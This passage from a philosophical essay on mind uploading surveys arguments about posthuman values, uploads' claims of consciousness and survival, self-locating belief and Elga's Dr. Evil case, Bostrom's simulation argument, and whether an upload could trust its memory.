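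Häggström, following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, calls the goals that reflection could settle on "convergence points". Nearly every goal is a convergence point if the orthogonality thesis is right, but there is probably only one such point if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. There could also be a handful, as in the model, and then a mind's starting point and early experiences would determine which it reached.

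Researchers could use emulation to test whether minds reach the same moral beliefs. They could start 1,000 copies of one person, give each the same arguments in a different random order, and see which conclusions nearly all of them reached. Those conclusions would not depend on the order, but they could still be wrong, because every copy would have the same blind spots. Repeating the test with people from different cultures would help reveal those blind spots. Where the copies disagreed, there would be no single answer to what the person would want on reflection, and whoever chose the order of the arguments would be choosing the person's values. The experiment would also raise the moral problems of making and ending copies.

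### Could anyone predict posthuman values?

The philosopher David Roden argues in *Posthuman Life* (2014) that we may be unable to know what posthumans will be like until some exist. He uses "posthuman" more narrowly than Bostrom, for descendants of humans or human technology that have become independent of human society. Roden is unconvinced by other philosophers' arguments that every mind must resemble ours in some basic ways, such as having beliefs and desires we could interpret. One of his reasons is that we don't fully understand even our own experience, so we can't use it to work out what all minds must have in common.

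Roden also imagines a being that can alter any part of itself. We explain people by their beliefs and desires, and this works because human minds change slowly and in familiar ways. A being that could rewrite itself completely might find such descriptions useless for predicting its own behaviour. Asking what it values might then make no more sense than asking what a weather system believes. If Roden is right, we could learn about such beings only by making them or becoming them, which would be dangerous because we wouldn't know beforehand whether they were friendly.

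Attempts so far to describe posthuman opinions tend to support him. In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers notes that the roboticist Murray Shanahan expects superintelligent beings to hold the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan finds most appealing. Chalmers jokes that, by the same reasoning, they will certainly be dualists like him. He thinks it more likely that they will have philosophical insights nobody has anticipated.

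The main reply to Roden is that all minds face some of the same constraints. Posthumans will need energy and matter whatever they want, and Bostrom argues that this makes some of their intermediate aims predictable. If they live among others of similar power, they will also need ways to make agreements and deal with cheats. Bostrom thinks that even an intelligent alien from a social species might resent free-riders and care about its reputation. Posthumans descended from uploads would start with such feelings and would have some reason to keep them.

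These constraints limit posthumans' behavior more than their ultimate goals. A society of honest traders could have almost any goals. The constraints also weaken for a mind with no equals, since it has nobody to bargain with. Predictions should therefore be most reliable for the first uploads, and less reliable with each major redesign. A monk in 1300 could have guessed that people today would love their children, trade with strangers and punish thieves, but probably not that millions of them would refuse to eat meat for the sake of the animals.

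## What would uploads believe about themselves and their world?

An accurate upload would start with all the original's opinions, so most of its first beliefs are easy to predict. It would still think that Paris is in France and that its brother owes it money. It would probably also still believe that it is conscious, that it lived the life it remembers, and that the world around it is what it seems, though any of these beliefs could be false for an upload.

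### What an upload's word is worth

A faithful emulation of someone who says "I am conscious" will say so too, whether or not it feels anything. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, helps to explain why. He distinguishes the "hard problem" of explaining why brain activity comes with experience at all from the *meta-problem* of explaining why people say there is a hard problem. Speech is behaviour, so if physical processes can explain all human behaviour, they can explain why people say this. An emulation that reproduced those processes would make the same remarks and seem just as puzzled by its own mind.

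If an accurate emulation would say "I am conscious" whether or not it was, someone who is 60% confident that emulations are conscious should still be 60% confident after hearing it say so. What an upload says about its consciousness is better evidence of whether the scan was accurate. An upload that suddenly denied having any feelings would probably be a bad copy, unless the original was one of the few philosophers who think consciousness is an illusion, in which case the denial would suggest the copy was accurate.

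Researchers could trace every spike that led an emulation to say it was conscious, which might solve the meta-problem of explaining why people say they are conscious. But White (2021) argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that each of the main positions on consciousness can explain these claims, and that we have no way to tell which explanation is right.

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed a test for machine consciousness in which researchers ask a machine about ideas that come easily to conscious beings, such as leaving one's body or surviving death. The researchers must first keep the machine from learning what humans say about consciousness, so that it can't repeat their words. An upload could not take this test, because it would remember a lifetime of human conversation.

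In Schneider's other test, surgeons replace a small part of a volunteer's brain with a chip and ask whether any experience is missing. If volunteers kept losing their sense of colour, for example, no matter how good the chip was, that would be a reason to doubt that chips can support experience. David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel object that the test relies on the volunteer's own reports, whose reliability is in doubt. A volunteer whose chip did the neurons' job perfectly would report that nothing was missing, like Joe at his basketball game, so the test could expose a bad chip but could not show that a good one preserves experience.

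### Why uploads would think they had survived

An upload would remember lying down to be scanned and then waking up. It would have this memory whether it was the same person or a new one, so the memory is no evidence of survival, though it would still be very persuasive. Chalmers expects that once people see friends go through gradual uploading and behave as usual, the idea that it kills people will seem "faintly ridiculous".

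People who believe they would survive uploading would also be more likely to choose it, so their view would be overrepresented among uploads. In the 2020 survey, about twice as many philosophers called uploading death as called it survival. If those who called it survival were ten times as likely to upload, they would supply about five-sixths of the uploads from the two groups. The rest would remember expecting to die and then waking up, and many would presumably change their minds. Uploads would also have practical reasons to believe they had survived, since their claims to the original's house and marriage might depend on being the same person.

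Even if nearly all uploads believed they had survived the procedure, their agreement would give a hesitant human almost no evidence that it was safe, because most doubters would have chosen not to upload and anyone the procedure had killed could not report it.

Uploads might disagree more about whether they are the original person if scanning left the brain intact. An upload whose original was still at home with the children would find it harder to think of itself as that person. It might see itself as a twin, or as one of several people who share a past.

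### Which copy am I?

Suppose a technician scans a sleeping woman without harming her, starts three copies, and lets all four wake in what looks like the same bedroom. Their experiences are identical, so none of them can tell whether she is the original. Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. The simplest rule for such beliefs is *indifference*, under which each of the four should be one quarter confident that she is the original.

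In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga defends this rule with a story. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he gets a message from people he knows never lie. They have made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and the duplicate is reading the same message. They will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think it 50% likely that he is the duplicate, and should surrender.

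Dr. Evil can't work out which of the two he is from his memory of being Dr. Evil, because he knows the duplicate seems to remember this too.

Elga's argument for an exactly equal split uses a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. Researchers toss it while a man named Al sleeps, and duplicate him however it lands. Elga makes three claims about what Al should think when he wakes:

1. The chance of heads is still 10%.
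2. It would still be 10% if he learned that he was Al.
3. It would still be 10% if he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The second claim implies that "tails and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al". The third implies that "tails and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al". The two tails cases are therefore equally likely, at 45% each. The heads cases are 5% each, so Al should be 50% confident that he is Al.

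To support the third claim, Elga imagines that the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails. He says that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that this is true only for someone who already accepts the equal split. Their formula gives these results:

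| Prior confidence that he is Al | Confidence in heads once he knows only one person woke |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 92% |

Someone who is fairly sure that he is Al should take waking up as evidence that the coin landed heads. Azhar and colleagues conclude that Elga's proof is circular, but still consider the equal split reasonable when there is no reason to favour either answer.

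*Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) rejects the equal split. A roulette player has good reason to give every number the same chance because she knows how the wheel works, but nobody has similar grounds for assigning a precise probability to a war or to the price of copper in twenty years. Weatherson thinks being unsure which copy you are is more like the second kind of ignorance. Al could give both possibilities the same range of probabilities, such as 20% to 80%. This avoids false precision but gives Dr. Evil little help in deciding whether to surrender.

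Adlam (2024) goes further in *Against Self-Location*, arguing that no way of dividing confidence between identical copies is rationally required. She says that when copies bet on which one they are, the odds they accept only reflect how much they care about each copy. Suppose the woman's three copies will be deleted in an hour, and each of the four minds can pay £40 for a ticket that pays £100 if its buyer is the original. Because they think alike, they will all buy or all refuse. If they all buy, they lose £60 between them, so they should refuse if they care about all four equally. But if they care only about money that somebody will live to spend, they should buy, because the original gains £60.

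This seems right about the bet, but copies also have to decide what to expect. If 1,000 identical copies are each about to open a door, and 999 will find a wall and one a garden, each would be foolish to expect the garden, even if she cared only about the copy who got it. Adlam would answer that we learned to expect the more common outcome from ordinary uncertainty, in which some physical process determines where we are, whereas nothing places a particular "me" in one copy or another. Most uploads would probably keep the habit anyway, because copies who expected the common outcome would usually be right.

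### Copies as a weapon

Elga admits that one consequence of his view makes him uncomfortable. Dr. Evil could protect himself by filling his base with hundreds of duplicate brains and arranging to torture any that surrendered. His enemies could answer with thousands, and he with millions. Biological brains are hard to duplicate, but uploads would make this "brain race" possible. A thief with a recent scan of an uploaded president could run 99 copies of her and threaten to hurt any that refused to sign a treaty. If the president accepted indifference and knew about the copies, she would be 99% confident that the threat applied to her.

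The thief would have to match everything the president could see and remember, because one wrong detail, such as that morning's news, could reveal to the copies that they were copies. The president could also announce in advance that she would never give in. If the thief believed her, making copies would be pointless.

Employers could produce the same uncertainty without threatening anyone. If Alexander's upload on permanent holiday knows that its employer makes 1,000 copies of it to work each morning, then under indifference it should wake up 99.9% confident that it is about to go to work.

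### The simulation argument

Similar reasoning applies to the whole world. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, considers what would happen if advanced civilisations ran "ancestor simulations", detailed re-creations of their own history. Despite the name, he has emulation in mind, since he assumes that the computer would reproduce the workings of each brain in fine detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, and that the people inside would be conscious. He argues that at least one of these statements is true:

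1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become able to run ancestor simulations.
2. Almost none of those that could run them do so.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Let f be the share of civilisations that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each of these runs. For every real history there are then fN simulated ones, so if all the histories contain about the same number of people, the share of people who live in simulations is:

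fN/(fN + 1)

If N is a million, the results are:

| Share of civilisations that run simulations (f) | Share of people who are simulated |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 99.9% |
| One in a million | 50% |
| One in a billion | 0.1% |

If f is one in a thousand and N is a million, fN is 1,000 and the share is 1,000/1,001. The share is low only if f is far smaller than one in N. Bostrom thinks N could be enormous, because a computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second. He allowed at most 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain. At the more recent estimate of 10¹⁹, emulating all 100 billion people who have ever lived, for 50 years each, would take about 1.5 × 10³⁹ operations, which that computer could perform in under two thousandths of a second.

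Bostrom does not conclude that we are simulated. In 2003 he suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three options. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025), he gives the third a "substantial probability" but declines to name a figure.

### What changes for a mind that knows it is a program

Many people dismiss the argument because they doubt that a computer could be conscious. An upload could hardly share that doubt, because it would regard its own experience as proof that programs can feel, even though others would have no reason to take its word for it.

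An upload would also know more about the first two options. Bostrom says that if we ran our own ancestor simulations, this would be strong evidence against both, and we would have to conclude that we were probably simulated. An upload might live in a society that was already running them.

A simulated society that runs its own simulations uses up the simulators' computing power, so Bostrom suggests that the simulators might step in or stop the program before this happens. If they usually did, most simulated people would live in times like ours, before anyone had built an upload. Living in a world full of uploads and giant computers would then be some evidence that the world is the original one. An upload should therefore be less sure that its world is simulated than the formula alone suggests.

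An upload would have a more immediate reason to doubt its surroundings. Anyone with a copy could run it in a fake office, which wouldn't require a planet-sized computer. If a superorganism tests each member with 1,000 simulated bribes, a member who receives a real one should be 99.9% confident that it is another test. Even a disloyal member would then refuse the bribe out of caution, so the tests would keep members honest but would no longer measure their loyalty.

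### Objections to the argument

A common objection is that the simulation would need too much computing power. Simulating every particle in the universe is probably impossible, as the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025. But Bostrom argues that the simulators would only need to fool the people inside. They could leave out the interior of the Earth, fill in what a microscope shows only when somebody looks, and edit the memory of anyone who noticed a mistake.

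The formula also had a flaw, which *A patch for the simulation argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) tries to repair. The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations have about as many people in their early history as those that don't. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand runs a million simulations, but each of the other 999 lasts so long without advancing that it has a million times as many people. Only about 0.1% of all people would then be simulated. One proposed repair is to assume that early histories don't differ so much in length, which is plausible but can't be checked.

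Birch's deeper objection, in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, is that accepting the argument requires us to trust what we have learned about computers while doubting what we have learned about our own bodies. If we are simulated, our physics may not be the simulators' physics, so we have little reason to trust it as a guide to what they can build. Bostrom replies that if we are simulated, the third option is true, and if we aren't, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument holds. His reply shows that the unreliability of simulated evidence isn't enough to escape the three options, but it doesn't show how likely the third one is.

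Birch allows that such selective doubt might be reasonable in unusual circumstances. An upload could well be in such circumstances, because it would have good evidence about what computers can do and would know that an engineer might have chosen how its body and surroundings appear.

Anyone who rejects indifference can also resist the last step, from "most people like me are simulated" to "I am probably simulated". Bostrom compares being simulated to carrying a harmless stretch of DNA that a known share of the population has. Without a test, you should think yourself as likely as anyone else to carry it. Adlam thinks it follows at most that if you care equally about all minds exactly like yours, you should act as though you were probably simulated.

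### Death and the end of a copy

Hanson expects most ems to be untroubled by the end of a spur, a copy that does an hour's work and then stops. He compares it to drinking too much at a party to remember the evening. Similarly, a patient given certain sedatives may be awake and talking during a minor operation and remember none of it, but nobody thinks this means a person has died.

The comparison will appeal to people who agree with Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters, since a nearly identical mind continues, missing only an hour. Others will reply that the spur, unlike the party guest, never wakes up the next day. Most uploads would probably side with Hanson, because people who saw a spur's ending as death would refuse to make spurs and so would leave fewer copies.

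An upload that believed its ending was harmless might still fear it. Human brains evolved to avoid death, and an accurate emulation would keep that fear. A spur might calmly agree at nine o'clock to end at ten, then beg for more time at five to ten. By then it might also have learned something or fallen in love, and so have more to lose than the hour it agreed to give up.

### Gods who are engineers

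Hanson predicts that ems will be religious, but he may have overlooked who would volunteer for scanning. Someone who believes that God gives each person an immaterial soul may doubt that a scanner can move it, and refuse to be uploaded. Other doctrines are more compatible with uploading. The philosopher John Hick, for example, argued that God could resurrect the dead by creating exact replicas of them in another world. A believer who accepts that a replica can be the same person has little reason to object to uploading.

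Uploads would see some religious ideas differently because they would know who ran their world. Bostrom notes that those running a simulation would resemble gods to the people inside, since they made the world, can watch everything in it, and can break its laws. In an upload's virtual city, the technical staff would have these powers. A miracle there would show only that someone had access to the controls, and an earthquake would happen because someone chose to cause it or failed to prevent it.

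The staff might also wonder whether their own world is simulated. Bostrom suggests that if nobody can be sure of living at the bottom level of reality, everyone has some reason to behave well, in case simulators reward or punish them. But nobody knows what behavior the simulators would reward or punish, and they might care more about being entertained than about kindness.

*Your Digital Afterlives* (2014), by the philosopher Eric Steinhart, bases a theory of the afterlife on computing. Steinhart thinks of the soul as something like a program that a body runs. Uploading is one way for the program to run again. Another is "promotion", in which the designers of a simulated world copy a person from it into their own world. He also describes "revision", in which each life has better versions in other, better universes. These future people are your counterparts, not strictly identical to you, and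 they continue your life much as tomorrow's you continues today's.

Steinhart's theory requires no supernatural beings, but it requires a long series of ever better universes, and nobody has observed any of them. Uploads may still find the theory more natural than most people do. Someone who has already woken up in a computer and has several living copies would not find it strange to hope for another version of herself somewhere else.

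### Could an upload trust its memory?

All these beliefs rely on memory, and somebody could edit an upload's memory. People's memories are already unreliable. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell told 24 adults a false story about getting lost in a shopping centre as a child, and about a quarter came to remember at least part of it. An engineer with access to an upload's synapses could presumably implant false memories more reliably, once researchers knew how brains store memories.

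An upload could not reasonably respond by doubting everything. It knows about memory editing only because it remembers learning about it, so if it threw out all its memories, it would lose its reason for suspicion. Elga describes a more sensible response, which is to trust memories partially. Suppose you know you have received memories from someone else's childhood, including one of a one-eyed teddy bear. You can be confident that somebody owned the bear, but not that you did. Similarly, a copy can trust its memory of a wedding as a record of what happened while doubting that it attended.

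Deliberately planted false memories are harder to deal with, because they may not record anyone's life. An upload should be most suspicious of memories that someone had a motive to plant, such as having agreed to work without pay or having always enjoyed the work. Bostrom mentions the far-fetched possibility that all suffering is a false memory, which a person could believe only when not in pain. More modestly, an employer could replace the memory of each bad day with a pleasant one, so that the upload would sincerely tell an inspector it had never been unhappy.

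Outside records would help an upload detect changes to its memory. The upload could keep a diary and each night send a stranger the diary's "hash", a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a single letter. If the upload's owner later rewrote both the diary and the upload's memory, the diary's hash would no longer match the one the stranger had. The stranger would have to make the comparison, because an owner who controlled the upload's senses could show it a false match.
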